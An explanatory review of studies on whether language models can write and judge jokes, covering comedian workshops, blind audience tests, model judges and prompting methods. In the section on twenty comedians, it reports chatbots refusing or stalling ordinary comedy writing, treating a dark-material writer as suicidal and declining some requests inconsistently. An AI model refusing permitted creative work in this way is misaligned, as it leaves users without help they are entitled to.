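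Joe Toplyn, a former late-night television writer, compared his own jokes with those of Witscript, a joke-writing program he built on ChatGPT. According to Undark's *AI Can Make You Laugh. But Can It Ever Be Truly Humorous?* (2025), Toplyn and the program spent three days writing jokes on eight news topics. Toplyn picked the best jokes from each set, and the comedian Mike Perkins performed them in North Hollywood. Toplyn and Ori Amir, a neuroscientist who also does stand-up, measured how long and how loudly the audience laughed. By these measures, the two sets were equally funny.

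The researchers' slides, *Can AI Make Us Laugh?*, point out that laughter is better evidence of amusement than a number on a form. They also list drawbacks: the audiences had only about 55 people, some people laugh louder than others, and laughter is contagious, so one loud fan can affect a joke's score. Toplyn sells Witscript, and he chose the jokes for both sides. The test shows that an experienced writer can get stage-worthy jokes out of such a program, which is different from a chatbot being funny on its own.

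### What raters believe about the author

People who think machines can't be funny may rate a joke lower when they know or suspect that a machine wrote it. Bower and Steyvers tested this in *Perceptions of AI engaging in human expression* (2021), using 60 jokes from Reddit and 20 by GPT-2. In their first experiment, 43 people rated each joke from 0 to 5 and guessed whether a person or an AI had written it.

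Raters attributed the funniest jokes to people, whatever the real source. Human jokes they thought were definitely human averaged 3.16, while human jokes they thought were definitely by an AI averaged 1.28. GPT-2's jokes showed the same pattern, with averages of 2.23 and 1.03. Raters may have suspected a machine and marked the joke down, or they may have disliked the joke and concluded that a machine wrote it. Guessing that a bad joke came from a machine would have been sensible in 2021, since GPT-2's jokes were much worse than the human ones.

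The second experiment helps separate these explanations. Bower and Steyvers told 83 new people who had supposedly written each joke, and labelled half of the human jokes as AI-written. Human jokes averaged 2.83 with the human label and 2.77 with the AI label. The data favoured no difference over some difference by about seven to one. So the label had little or no effect, and the pattern in the first experiment probably arose because people guessed the author from the joke's quality.

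Joshi (2025), in *Evaluating Human Perception and Bias in AI-Generated Humor*, got a different result with jokes by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People who didn't know the source rated the jokes 3.34 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.93 from people who knew an AI had written them. But the experiment divided 174 people into six groups, so each of these averages came from only about 29 people. Two other groups rated mixtures of human and AI jokes, one in alternating order and the other in random order, and their ratings differed by 0.3 to 0.5 points. The 0.4-point gap could therefore be largely due to who happened to be in each group.

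Claude's jokes were harder to recognise as machine-written than GPT-2's. Joshi's blind group saw only Claude's jokes but attributed 57% of them to people, and felt fairly confident in their guesses. In 2021, people mistook 21% of GPT-2's jokes for human ones.

People may underrate a model's jokes when they know a model wrote them, but nobody knows by how much, and the effect may depend on the audience and the jokes. Hiding the source is safer, though people may still suspect a machine when they see a bad joke. A test that asks them to guess the author as they rate can't show whether their suspicions affected the ratings.

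### Twenty comedians at work

Comedians who write with a chatbot know they are using one, and they judge it by whether it helps them produce an act. In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran three-hour workshops with 20 professional comedians who performed live and already used AI in their work. Ten took part at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and ten later online. The researchers paid each comedian £300.

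The comedians spent about 45 minutes trying to write material they would be comfortable performing. The Edinburgh group used ChatGPT 3.5, and the others chose between ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard. They then filled in questionnaires and discussed the experience in groups. One questionnaire measured the tools' Creativity Support Index, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects qualities such as enjoyment and whether the results were worth the effort. The average was 54.6, where 90 is excellent and 50 is mediocre.

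The average index score rose from 50 in August to 60 in the later workshops, but with ten people in each group, the difference could easily be chance. Full-time stand-ups gave lower scores than improvisers, actors and dancers. Most of the comedians enjoyed the session, but most weren't proud of what they had written. The index measures how useful a tool is to a writer, so a mediocre score doesn't mean an audience would have found the jokes mediocre.

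In the discussions, some comedians said that the models were good for a quick first draft or the structure of a scene, but the comedians usually had to add the funny part themselves. One said that a model could often provide the set-up, but "I more often than not provide the punchline". Six called the outputs bland or generic, and one compared them to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". Asking for something more specific generally didn't help.

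Comedians also complained that the models were too cautious. One who wrote dark material said the model responded as though they were suicidal and stopped helping. Another asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and got a statement about respect and inclusion, while a request for one from a white man's perspective succeeded. Several said comedians want to write the offensive version first and decide for themselves what to cut. Refusals at the start prevent this, and they can most affect comedians who joke about their own minority.

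Many comedians thought the models' deeper problem was that they lacked a point of view. One said that the model had "no perspective, so it couldn't take any risks". Others said that their own comedy drew on their memories, and that a joke that works in Los Angeles may fail in Raleigh. A chatbot has no information about the audience or the performer unless someone describes them.

Twenty comedians are too few to represent the profession. These were also unusually open to AI, so the researchers think other comedians might have been more negative. The researchers expected complaints about bland language, stereotypes, censorship and missing context, and asked about these subjects, which may have encouraged such complaints. Comedians also have good reasons to hope that a chatbot can't do their job, and Hollywood's writers were on strike in 2023, partly over AI.

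### Why comedians and audiences disagree

The comedians and the blind raters could both be right, since they were judging different things. A student who gives a headline 3 out of 6 has found it mildly amusing, while a comedian needs lines that make a room laugh, suit the act and don't sound like anyone else's. Passable jokes may therefore be useless to a stand-up but helpful to someone writing a wedding speech.

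Comedians also see much more of a model's output than raters do. Someone who works with a chatbot for 45 minutes soon notices that its jokes resemble each other, which a rater who sees three of them can't know. When comedians call the jokes bland, they are mostly complaining about many jokes together, and any one of those jokes might do quite well in a blind test.

Expertise could also make comedians harder to please, but they still disagree with one another. In another study from the 2026 workshop proceedings, Amir, Ngo and colleagues had three professional comedians rate 400 jokes by GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 for originality and funniness. Automated measures of originality correlated at only 0.40 with the comedians' originality ratings, but this was most of the correlation any measure could have achieved, given how much the comedians disagreed. Gorenz and Schwarz preferred lay raters for a different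 reason: comedy writers lose work only if the public likes the machine's jokes.

### What working writers have said since

Based on the results, Schwarz calls language models "a serious employment threat" to comedy writers in *Think you're funny?* (Gersema, 2024), a news release from his university. Toplyn, who has worked as a comedy writer, told Information Age that he sees little threat to professionals (*Can AI help humans be funnier*, 2024). He also thinks Witscript is funnier than ordinary chatbots because it follows specific steps that people use to construct jokes. He sells the program, so he has a reason to praise it and to reassure comedians who might buy it.

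LateNighter's *No Joke*, a profile of Toplyn, gives examples of people who might want such a program, including someone with a speech to give at a club and someone who wants to be more amusing on a dating app. These people compete with amateurs, so the blind tests are a better guide for them than the comedians' complaints. But the profile also mentions writers applying for jobs on late-night shows, who would be competing with professionals.

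Live comedy is harder for a chatbot. The radio station KCRW reported on a show in which three comedians were clearly beating ChatGPT at games such as improvising songs. KCRW noted that ChatGPT was at a disadvantage because it wasn't allowed to make fun of people. In Gorenz and Schwarz's test, ChatGPT had done best at insults, but its targets were imaginary friends who sang or cooked badly. Mocking a real person is riskier, and a comedian can stop if that person looks upset.

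Esteban Gast, one of the comedians in the show, could imagine an AI writing a satisfying one-liner but thought live comedy was entirely different. Comedians respond to the audience and build up inside jokes with them over an evening. Abby Feldman, who was also in the show, said that people have "trauma and life experience to pull from" and that this made them funnier "for now".

Recordings of stand-up fit these accounts. Zribi and colleagues, also in the 2026 proceedings, analysed 90 filmed specials and found that audiences laughed more at personal and bodily topics than at geopolitics. Across 24 topics, audiences also laughed less at those where comedians moved more, perhaps because comedians stand still just before a punch line. These are comparisons between topics, so they don't show that standing still makes a joke funnier. But a text-only test leaves out the performer's body, and a chatbot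 has no bodily experiences of its own to describe.

In *Not Human, Funnier*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an AI performer that joked about being an AI. An audience of 32 found it funnier than an ordinary GPT performer. Before building it, the researchers interviewed five people with experience of comedy, including three stand-ups, and watched recordings of stand-up to see how comedians use their ethnicity, gender or community as material.

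Huang and colleagues changed the performer's interface, way of interacting and instructions, so the new material may not explain the whole result. They also didn't compare the performer with a human comedian. But the result suggests that the lack of a point of view, which Mirowski's comedians complained about, is partly due to design. Huang and colleagues gave their performer a position to joke from, while an ordinary chatbot has to supply its own when a user asks only for something funny.

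## Whether models can tell which joke is funnier

A program can ask a language model for many jokes and show the user only the best one, if something can identify it. That could be a model judge, a language model that scores or compares jokes in place of people. Developers can also train models on a judge's judgments, but its mistakes would then carry over into the jokes those models write.

Picking the best of many jokes requires an accurate judge. Suppose a program enters 64 jokes in a knockout tournament with six rounds. If the judge picks the better joke 60% of the time, the best joke wins the tournament with probability $0.6^6$, or about 5%, compared with 1.6% for a random draw. If the judge is right 82% of the time, the chance rises to 30%.

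*lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* describes the system that won the English contest. The system had Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 write 50 candidates for each item, then chose among them. The paper argues that selecting jokes, rather than writing them, is often the bottleneck.

### One card out of ten

In the party game Cards Against Humanity, players complete a prompt on a black card with a rude or absurd phrase from a white card. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) used records from an online version, in which one person sees a prompt and ten white cards and picks the funniest. Between January and March 2026, they gave 4,947 of these rounds to five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. Each model played every round twice, with the white cards in a different random order. The researchers told the models that profanity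 and political incorrectness were allowed, and asked for a choice without reasoning.

The models matched the person's choice in 13 to 18% of rounds, with Claude doing best. Random choice would have matched 10%. A crude program that ignored the prompt and picked whichever white card had the best record in other games matched 19%. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because that program had learned from 84,110 rounds of human play and the models had seen none. But some cards are clearly popular whatever the prompt, and the models took only partial advantage of this.

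Depending on the pair, two models chose the same card in 21 to 45% of rounds. Part of this agreement came from biases that had little to do with the joke. DeepSeek favoured the third card in the list and Grok the last. Four of the five models picked cards about bodies and bodily functions 31 to 40% of the time, compared with 21% for people. These four also chose more sexual cards than people did, while GPT-5.2 chose fewer. All five picked cards about politics or identity less often than people, which Fettach and colleagues think may result from safety training. A statistical program given only the topics and positions of the white cards, but not the prompt, could predict 17% of GPT-5.2's choices and 36% of Grok's.

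The records contain only one person's choice per round, so they can't show how often two people would pick the same card. Without that figure, it's hard to say how bad 13 to 18% is. If $p_k$ is the share of people who would choose card $k$, two people picked at random agree with probability

$$\sum_k p_k^2$$

while the best possible predictor always names the favourite card and is right with probability $\max_k p_k$. Suppose 28% of people would choose the favourite and 8% would choose each of the other nine. Two people would then agree only 13.6% of the time, although a perfect predictor would be right 28% of the time. In this invented case, a model that scored 15% would match a person slightly more often than another person would, and would still miss much of what is predictable.

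The same reasoning applies to the finding that the models agreed with each other more than with people. Each model repeated its own choice in 50 to 63% of rounds, even when the cards were in a different order. Two models that choose fairly consistently can agree often, but anyone would have trouble matching a different stranger each round. The models' unusual preferences for certain topics are better evidence that their taste differs from people's.

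We can't estimate the missing figure for human agreement on the card game from studies of other material, because their results differ widely. These studies often report kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.49 for 20 people who rated cartoon captions. In *Memes-as-Replies*, Kohita and Yoshioka (2026) asked crowd workers whether panels from a manga made funny replies to social media posts, and the kappa was −0.02.

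### Explaining a joke and ranking it

Tests that ask models to explain jokes suggest that poor understanding is no longer the main reason they misjudge which joke is funnier. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) introduces HumorBench, a test built from about 300 captioned cartoons, many of them from *The New Yorker*'s caption contest. In one, a politician tells a crowd of woodland animals, "As a weasel, I need your vote." A full explanation must mention that people call politicians weasels and that the word also means the animal. The models read a description of each cartoon and explained the joke in their own words, and GPT-4o checked the explanation against a list of such points.

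OpenAI's o3 covered 87.5% of the points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered about 80%. On the 100 points that models most often missed, o3 covered 60%. In one of these cartoons, an elf at a computer says that a message from Santa goes "way, way beyond jolly", and no model identified the message as an unwanted advance from a boss. GPT-4o's grades matched a human expert's in 92% of a sample, but its mistakes tended to be too lenient, so the real scores may be a little lower.

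Models can also mislabel ordinary sentences as jokes. *Pun Unintended* (2025) reports average accuracy above 83% on existing tests of pun detection. Accuracy fell by 50% on sentences altered slightly so that they only resembled puns. ChatGPT had similar trouble with altered jokes in 2023.

Even o3 did much worse when it had to choose the funnier of two captions. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) showed it pairs in which voters had ranked one caption in the top ten for its cartoon and the other around 1,000th. It picked the higher-ranked caption 69% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When one caption ranked in the thirties and the other just below 300th, o3 got 55%. Similarly, Kohita and Yoshioka found that models could pick out a clearly funny manga reply among unfunny ones but struggled when the candidates were similar.

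When o3 ranked captions, it saw the cartoons, but for HumorBench it read descriptions of them, so trouble interpreting images might explain part of the gap. A more basic reason is that an explanation can be correct whether or not the joke is good. The thousandth-best caption usually contains a joke too, and a model can explain both that joke and a higher-ranked one without knowing which made more people laugh.

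### Learning one audience's taste

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, found that a model could learn much of this from examples. They took 279 cartoons from the caption contest and made 20 pairs of captions for each, 5,580 in all. Half were easy pairs, with a top-ten caption against one ranked around 1,000th, and half were hard pairs from the thirties and the low 300s. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o to name the caption that voters had ranked higher. For each pair, the model got a description of the cartoon, the two captions, and an explanation of each caption by another OpenAI model, o1-preview. These are the results on 100 cartoons that weren't in the training data, with human experts for comparison:

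| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompting only | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned without explanations | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned with explanations | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Five experts, average | 78% | 61.6% |
| Five experts, majority vote | 84% | 66% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68% |

Bob Mankoff, the former cartoon editor who created the contest, scored highest among the experts. The experts judged only one easy and one hard pair for each of 50 cartoons, so their scores are uncertain by several points. Fine-tuning brought GPT-4o to about their level, but the experiment is too small to show whether the model beat the average expert.

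Comedy experts may also disagree with the crowd. Vural and colleagues tested one professional captionist, who agreed with the voters on 60% of easy pairs and 40% of hard ones. They suggest that experts care more about originality and craft, while voters prefer accessible jokes. Zhou and colleagues' model learned the voters' taste, which may not be what a comedian wants from a judge.

Describing the audience to the model improved its accuracy much less than training did. Zhou and colleagues tried nine personas, including a literature student and Mankoff. The most successful, a female lawyer, raised GPT-4o's accuracy on easy pairs from 73.5% to 76.5%, and the Mankoff persona made no difference. *Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity* (2026) reports a similar result for one model predicting which card another would choose. Telling it which model it was predicting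 helped only modestly, while showing it that model's earlier choices helped a lot, especially when the reasons for them were included.

The 5,580 pairs are a small training set, but the rankings behind them required a very large number of votes. Fettach and colleagues put the wider collection at 250 million caption ratings. Few other kinds of comedy have nearly as much rating data, and a judge trained on one audience's ratings may be of little use for another audience.

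The SemEval winners tested this by training simple statistical models on human choices from three sources, which were Reddit votes, paid raters and visitors to a joke-comparison website. A language model first described how two jokes differed on 17 features, such as wordplay and a clear punch line, and each statistical model then estimated how much those features mattered to its audience. When tested on the source they were trained on, the statistical models matched people's choices in 83% of pairs for Reddit, 64% for paid raters and 77% for the website. The model trained on Reddit matched only 52% and 51% on the other two sources, barely better than chance. The model trained on paid raters transferred better, matching 72% on Reddit and 66% on the website.

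As a baseline, the team asked a language model which joke was better. Its choice matched people's in 32 to 41% of pairs. Scores so far below the 50% expected from guessing are strange. Some replies might have named no winner, so the scores probably exaggerate how bad an untrained judge is.

### Ranking the joke writers

A model judge can also compare joke-writing models with each other, which would take people a very long time. Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorRank*, first had a judge rate four aspects of each joke from 1 to 5, but 88.5% of the jokes got the same total, and on 31% of headlines every joke tied. Sakabe and colleagues found a similar problem with Japanese comedy answers. People gave irrelevant answers an average of 0.68 out of 4 for funniness, while models often scored such answers highly and barely distinguished the players' winning answers from their worst.

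Ajayi and Mitra therefore had the judge compare two jokes at a time. Nine models each wrote one joke per prompt for 700 prompts, and the judge compared every pair of jokes written for the same prompt, for a total of 25,200 duels. It named a winner or a tie, gave a short reason, and tagged features such as absurdity in the winner and a weak punch line in the loser. The researchers turned these verdicts into Bradley-Terry ratings, which use the same formula as the SemEval contest's Elo scores, so the chance of one model beating another depends only on the gap between their ratings. Elo normally updates the ratings after each duel, so the order of the duels matters, but Bradley-Terry uses all the results at once.

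Suppose models A, B and C fight 30 duels with each opponent. A beats B 20 times, and B beats C 20 times, so the odds are two to one in each pairing. The formula gives a model with a lead of $d$ points odds of winning of $10^{d/400}$ to one, so two-to-one odds correspond to a gap of $400\log_{10}2$, or about 120 points. If the average rating is 1,000, the three ratings are 1,120, 1,000 and 880. The 240-point gap between A and C predicts odds of four to one, or 24 wins for A. If A wins 24, the ratings fit perfectly. Real results rarely do, so the program finds the ratings that make the observed results most probable.

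With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, GPT-5 ranked first on both sets of prompts. On the larger set, it had a rating of 1,315 and Kimi K2 had 1,242, so GPT-5 should win about 60% of their head-to-head comparisons. A small model that Ajayi and Mitra had trained for humour came third on the larger set and fourth on the smaller one.

### When two judges agree

Ajayi and Mitra repeated all the duels with a second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, and report an agreement of 0.889 between the two rankings. This figure is Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of models in two rankings. Nine models make 36 pairs. The judges put 34 in the same order and two in the opposite order, so

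$$\tau=\frac{34-2}{36}\approx0.889$$

The judges agreed less on single duels, naming the same result in 82.9% of them. Rankings are steadier because each depends on thousands of duels, so a judge's random mistakes tend to cancel out.

Mistakes that both judges make don't cancel out. If both prefer long jokes, both will rank a wordy model too high, and more duels will only make that ranking look more certain. Judges are likely to share such preferences. *Puns Lost in Translation* (2026), summarising earlier research on model judges, lists leniency, a bias towards longer text, and sometimes a preference for text from the judge's own model family. Larson (2026), in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, found that a model standing in for an audience was more likely to laugh if the conversation already contained laughter.

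Ajayi and Mitra chose these two judges after rejecting four others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly because those four seemed to favour their own jokes. The rejected judges all named the same winner in only 44% of the duels they shared, so 0.889 isn't typical of model pairs in general. In a trial with five headlines, GPT-5 and Gemini each preferred their own jokes in 87.5% of duels. This is weak evidence of bias in GPT-5, since the Llama judge also gave it 84% of its duels on the full set of headlines. Llama gave Gemini only 63% of its duels, so the trial is stronger evidence of bias in Gemini.

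To compare the judges with people, Ajayi and Mitra had three master's students choose the funnier joke in 90 pairs, without knowing which models had written them. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.42 among the students, 0.43 when the Llama judge was added to the group, and 0.41 when Qwen was added instead. The two judges had an alpha of 0.51 with each other. On these pairs, a model judge therefore agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with one another, which is a more encouraging result than the card game's. But the students agreed only moderately, all three had studied humour or language technology, and 90 pairs are too few to rule out a modest difference between the judges and people.

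An earlier check by the same researchers was less favourable. In *HumorGen*, three people compared 60 pairs of jokes and all agreed on 31.7% of them. The model judge matched their consensus on 35 pairs (58.3%). *HumorGen* calls this well above chance, but if none of the pairs were ties, random guessing would match about 30.

Neither check shows whether people would rank the nine models in the same order. The SemEval contest could provide a better test, because people have already voted on its jokes. A researcher could have model judges rank the same entries, then count how many pairs of systems the judges and voters put in the same order.

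## What prompting changes

The most direct test of whether a writer can be funny on request is to give the same writer the same material with and without the request, then have people rate the results without knowing which is which. Amir and Biederman (2016), in *The Neural Correlates of Humor Creativity*, came close to this with human writers. They showed drawings from *New Yorker* cartoons, without any text, to 13 professional comedians, nine amateurs, and a comparison group of 18 students and academics. Before each drawing, participants saw either the word "Humorous", which meant they should think of a funny caption, or "Expected", which meant a mundane one that still suited the drawing. They had 15 seconds to think of a caption while a scanner recorded their brain activity.

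No participant saw a drawing twice, and about equal numbers of people captioned each drawing under each instruction. Participants later wrote down the captions they remembered, and 81 psychology students rated how funny these were. In all three groups, the captions meant to be funny scored significantly higher than the mundane ones. The raters didn't find the professionals' captions funnier than anyone else's, possibly because the researchers had chosen drawings without the odd details that comedians usually look for. The gap between funny and mundane captions was also smaller for the professionals than for the students and academics. Several professionals said they had trouble keeping funny ideas out of the mundane captions.

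People can therefore be at least somewhat funnier when told to be. The raters saw only the captions that participants remembered, and Amir and Biederman don't state whether the raters knew which instruction had produced each one. "Expected" was also an instruction to be dull, so the experiment compares trying to be funny with trying not to be.

The same experiment with a language model is hard to find. Nearly all the experiments on prompting compare one way of asking for humour with another, so they can't show how much funnier the request itself makes the output. A researcher could easily test this by giving a model 100 drawings and asking for a funny caption, a mundane caption, or simply a caption, then shuffling the captions and having people rate how funny they are. The captions from the third instruction would also show how funny the model is by default. A chatbot would probably have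 less trouble than a comedian in writing the mundane captions.

### A bare request and a subject

A user who types only "Tell me a funny joke" will probably get a stock joke, like the 25 that ChatGPT kept repeating in 2023. Models repeat themselves on other kinds of request too. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open models on requests that have many good answers. When they asked a randomly chosen model 50 times for a single answer, it gave only about 14 different ones on average.

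A model can adapt a stock joke to fit a named subject, even though naming one should rule out most stock jokes. When Zhang and colleagues asked five times for a joke about drinking, they got five versions of the old pun about scientists who don't trust atoms, now set in a bar or among drunks. In one, the reason was that when atoms drink, "they make up everything". Five requests for a joke about cars all produced the same one, about a car that got a flat tyre from a fork in the road.

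A more unusual subject or a tighter constraint, such as the acronyms Gorenz and Schwarz used, leaves less room for this. But they didn't run the same test without the constraint, so the size of its effect is unknown.

### Examples

Examples in the prompt show the model which kind of comic writing the user wants. They make text of that kind more likely without retraining the model, just as a page of puns makes another pun more likely. But the model may copy the examples' wording or subjects.

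*RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* describes a system that gives the model example jokes. Its developers collected 98 jokes and labelled each with its mechanism, such as irony or role reversal. For each news headline, the program finds the 12 jokes closest in meaning, narrows them to four, and adds those to the prompt with an instruction to borrow only mechanisms and angles, not wording. The developers thought the examples improved the output more than any other change they made, especially when the contest required two barely related words. They judged this by reading the outputs themselves, and the contest's voters never compared versions with and without the examples.

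### A comic persona

Users can also tell a model whom to imitate. In the mixture example, this narrows the plausible authors from comic writers in general to one comedian. Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement Undermines Safety*, tested this by having six open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, write punch lines for 10,000 joke set-ups from Reddit. One prompt only asked the model to complete the joke and make it funny. The other also told it to "speak exactly like" one of 50 famous comedians, such as Robin Williams or Bob Hope.

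The personas made the jokes more offensive. A program that detects stereotypes flagged 59.1% of the jokes written in a comedian's style, compared with 54.9% of the others. A second program flagged 75.8% of the comedian-style jokes as toxic, compared with 70.9% of the others. When a language model did the labelling, the share of toxic jokes rose from 34.6% to 39.3%, but the share of stereotyped ones hardly changed. Some of the 50 comedians are known for edgy material, so part of the increase may be accurate imitation.

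It is less clear whether the personas made the jokes funnier. Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues reported in the abstract of their 2025 preprint that role prompts raised humour scores further, but they dropped this claim from the published abstract (2026). They did not have people compare the jokes with and without a persona in either version. The AI performer that joked about being an AI amused a live audience more than an ordinary AI performer did, but its designers had changed much more than the prompt. *HumorGen* uses comic personas to make training data instead.

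### Thinking before joking

Asking a model to reason first lets it draft a punch line before it writes the set-up. Zhang and colleagues compared this method with several others, using 100 topics from a Reddit forum for dad jokes and ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They collected 30 jokes per topic with each method. The table shows their results averaged over the ten models. Variety is 100% minus the average similarity between jokes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the jokes for quality.

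| Method | Example of the prompt | Variety | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joke at a time | "Tell a joke about coffee" | 30.0% | 84.0 |
| Reasoning first | "Think step-by-step, then tell a joke" | 39.9% | 82.2 |
| Plain list | "Tell 5 jokes about coffee" | 57.5% | 83.9 |
| Further jokes in the same conversation | "Tell another joke about coffee" | 57.6% | 84.2 |
| List with probabilities | "Tell 5 jokes with their probabilities" | 62.5% | 82.8 |

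Telling models to reason first made their jokes more varied but not better. The small drop in quality comes mostly from one model, DeepSeek-R1, whose score fell from 83.7 to 62.7. The average for the other nine barely moved. The instruction may have been redundant for DeepSeek-R1, which already reasons before it answers, but that wouldn't explain such a large fall. Without the instruction, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, another reasoning model, scored 56% and 49% for variety, while the other eight scored 31% or less. Reasoning may already reduce repetition in models that do it automatically.

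There is little human evidence on whether prompting a model to reason makes its jokes funnier. *HumorSkills*, by Kim and Chilton, reports that the GPT-4 jokes in Winters and Van der Stockt's study of improvised comedy came from prompts that asked for reasoning. Those jokes did about as well as improvised ones, but nobody performed GPT-4 jokes written without reasoning for comparison.

### Asking for several jokes at once

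When a model writes a list of jokes, its context contains the jokes it has already written, whereas a new conversation starts without them. Its training text contains few lists that repeat a joke, so the model is more likely to continue with a different one.

Zhang and colleagues proposed a more elaborate version called verbalized sampling, in which the model gives each item in the list a probability. One of their prompts is "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". In another, they tell the model to pick responses each with a probability below 0.10, which steers it away from the most typical ones. In their tests, lowering this limit made the outputs more varied.

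The method rests on the idea that mode collapse affects whatever the user asks for. A collapsed model asked for a joke gives its most typical joke, and asked for a list, it gives its most typical list. Asked for jokes with probabilities, it gives its most typical set of probabilities, which could resemble the wider spread of the base model. If the model lists jokes $y_1$ to $y_k$ with stated probabilities $p_1$ to $p_k$, and a program picks one according to those probabilities, the chance of getting joke $y$ is

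$$P(y)=\sum_{i:\,y_i=y}p_i$$

If the list included every joke and each stated probability matched the base model's, this would restore the base model's variety exactly. If each stated probability were off by at most some small amount, the result would be off by no more than that amount.

Zhang and colleagues found some support for this when they asked for US states. The probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave were close to how often each state's name appeared in a large collection of training text. But there are only 50 states, whereas a list of five coffee jokes leaves out nearly all coffee jokes.

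Suppose a completely collapsed model always lists the same five jokes, with probabilities of 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8%. If a program picks a joke according to these probabilities, two users have about a 27% chance of getting the same one. If it picks evenly instead, the chance is 20%. Asking the model for a single joke would give both users the same one every time. In this example, the variety comes from the list, and the probabilities slightly reduce it. Asking for probabilities can help only if it leads the model to list different jokes.

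### Whether the probabilities add anything

People's ratings of the jokes show the same pattern. Pairs of Qwen3-235B's jokes averaged 1.83 out of 4 for dissimilarity when they came from single requests, 2.93 when they came from a plain list, and 3.01 when they came from verbalized sampling. The plain list therefore achieved 93% of verbalized sampling's improvement over single requests. The remaining 0.08 points are too small to mean much with only 30 rated pairs per method.

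Verbalized sampling did more for other kinds of writing. Poems scored 1.90 for single requests, 2.07 for a list and 2.39 with probabilities. For stories, which were written by different models, a list barely changed the score (2.74 to 2.76), but adding probabilities raised it to 3.06. One possible reason is that training data from the web contains many lists of jokes but few lists of short stories.

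Neither method improved the quality scores. All five methods in the table scored within two points of each other, but model judges are unreliable enough that they might have missed real differences. On jokes, the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini gained more variety over single requests (37 percentage points) than GPT-4.1 did (33), although Zhang and colleagues report that larger models benefit more from their method.

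Liu and colleagues ran a tougher test in 2026. Their measure adds up the quality scores of the different answers in a set and divides the total by the best possible total for a set of that size. Duplicates add nothing, and bad answers add little. They used 92 requests with many good answers, including one for a funny joke. For sets of 50 answers, GPT-4o scored 11.0% when asked for a plain list and 8.7% when the same prompt also asked for probabilities. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 10.0% and 9.2%. When the instructions were in the system prompt, asking for probabilities in Zhang and colleagues' original wording scored about the same as asking for a plain list, so Liu and colleagues left the method out of their main experiments. Both models are old, but a user who wants different jokes loses little by asking for ten without probabilities.

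A varied list can still consist of old jokes. Verbalized sampling replaced the five atom jokes with five unrelated ones about drinking. One was about a ghost who orders vodka in a bar that doesn't serve spirits. Another was "I'm on a whiskey diet. I've lost three days already", a line often credited to the comedian Tommy Cooper. Some of the less familiar jokes didn't work, such as one in which Snow White leaves her prince for always "taking her for Grunted".

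Liu and colleagues found that the quality of answers fell and became more uneven as a list went on. Answers in lists were also about two thirds shorter than answers to single requests, which would be a problem for a comic story, though perhaps not for a one-liner.

### Choosing the best one

A long list is most useful if something then picks out the best joke. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* tested this approach with four prompts in sequence. A planner writes a premise, two clashing ways of seeing the situation, and an idea for the punch line. A writer produces 12 jokes from the plan, avoiding stale openings such as "Turns out...". The third prompt is for criticising the jokes and revising one or two of them. A judge scores them all and picks one. The developers thought that increasing the candidates from four to 12 made a clear difference, because the jokes stopped merely echoing the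 headline.

The contest's voters were less impressed. The organisers had entered a baseline of their own, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote each joke from a single prompt. These are the Elo scores from people's votes:

| Language | RAGthoven | Single-prompt baseline |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1045 | 1081 |
| Spanish | 1182 | 1140 |
| Chinese | 1045 | 1053 |

The two systems were statistically tied in all three languages. Even if the gaps are real, a 42-point lead means winning 56% of the votes. In English, nine systems shared first place, including the one that chose among 50 candidates per item. That system scored 1041, also below the baseline.

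This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the four prompts, because the system also ran on a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Voters would have to compare it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 answering a single prompt. But a large effect from the extra steps should have been visible anyway. The developers also built two versions in which the model could call the four steps as tools, for up to 24 or 36 rounds. On 12 test items, the developers didn't find these jokes any better.

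### Separating observation from the joke

Other systems use their extra steps to find material for a joke. *On the Wings of Imagination* describes one that captions cartoons in three stages. The system first lists what is in the picture and which parts clash. It then follows chains of association from the odd parts, with help from a database of jokes, and finally writes a caption. For a drawing of an office meeting with gigantic coffee cups, it went from coffee to milk to cow and wrote "HR says we can expense a cow now". When asked directly for a caption, GPT-4o wrote about a team meeting that runs on caffeine and ambition.

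The paper reports an average improvement of about 7% over competing methods. The cow caption is less impressive than it looks, because the human caption for the same drawing was "Could you please pass me a cow?" and the model may have seen the cartoon in training, as it comes from a public collection.

Kim and Chilton built a similar system that writes captions in the style of young Instagram users, and had people rate them. GPT-4o first describes the photo in detail and suggests what might be funny about it. It then lists ten conflicts from everyday life that the photo could stand for, such as a break-up or a bad group project. A second model writes 15 captions about the photo itself and 15 about the conflicts. A third ranks all 30 and keeps five. For a photo of a worker spraying water on a demolition site, one caption was "me mopping up my last relationship".

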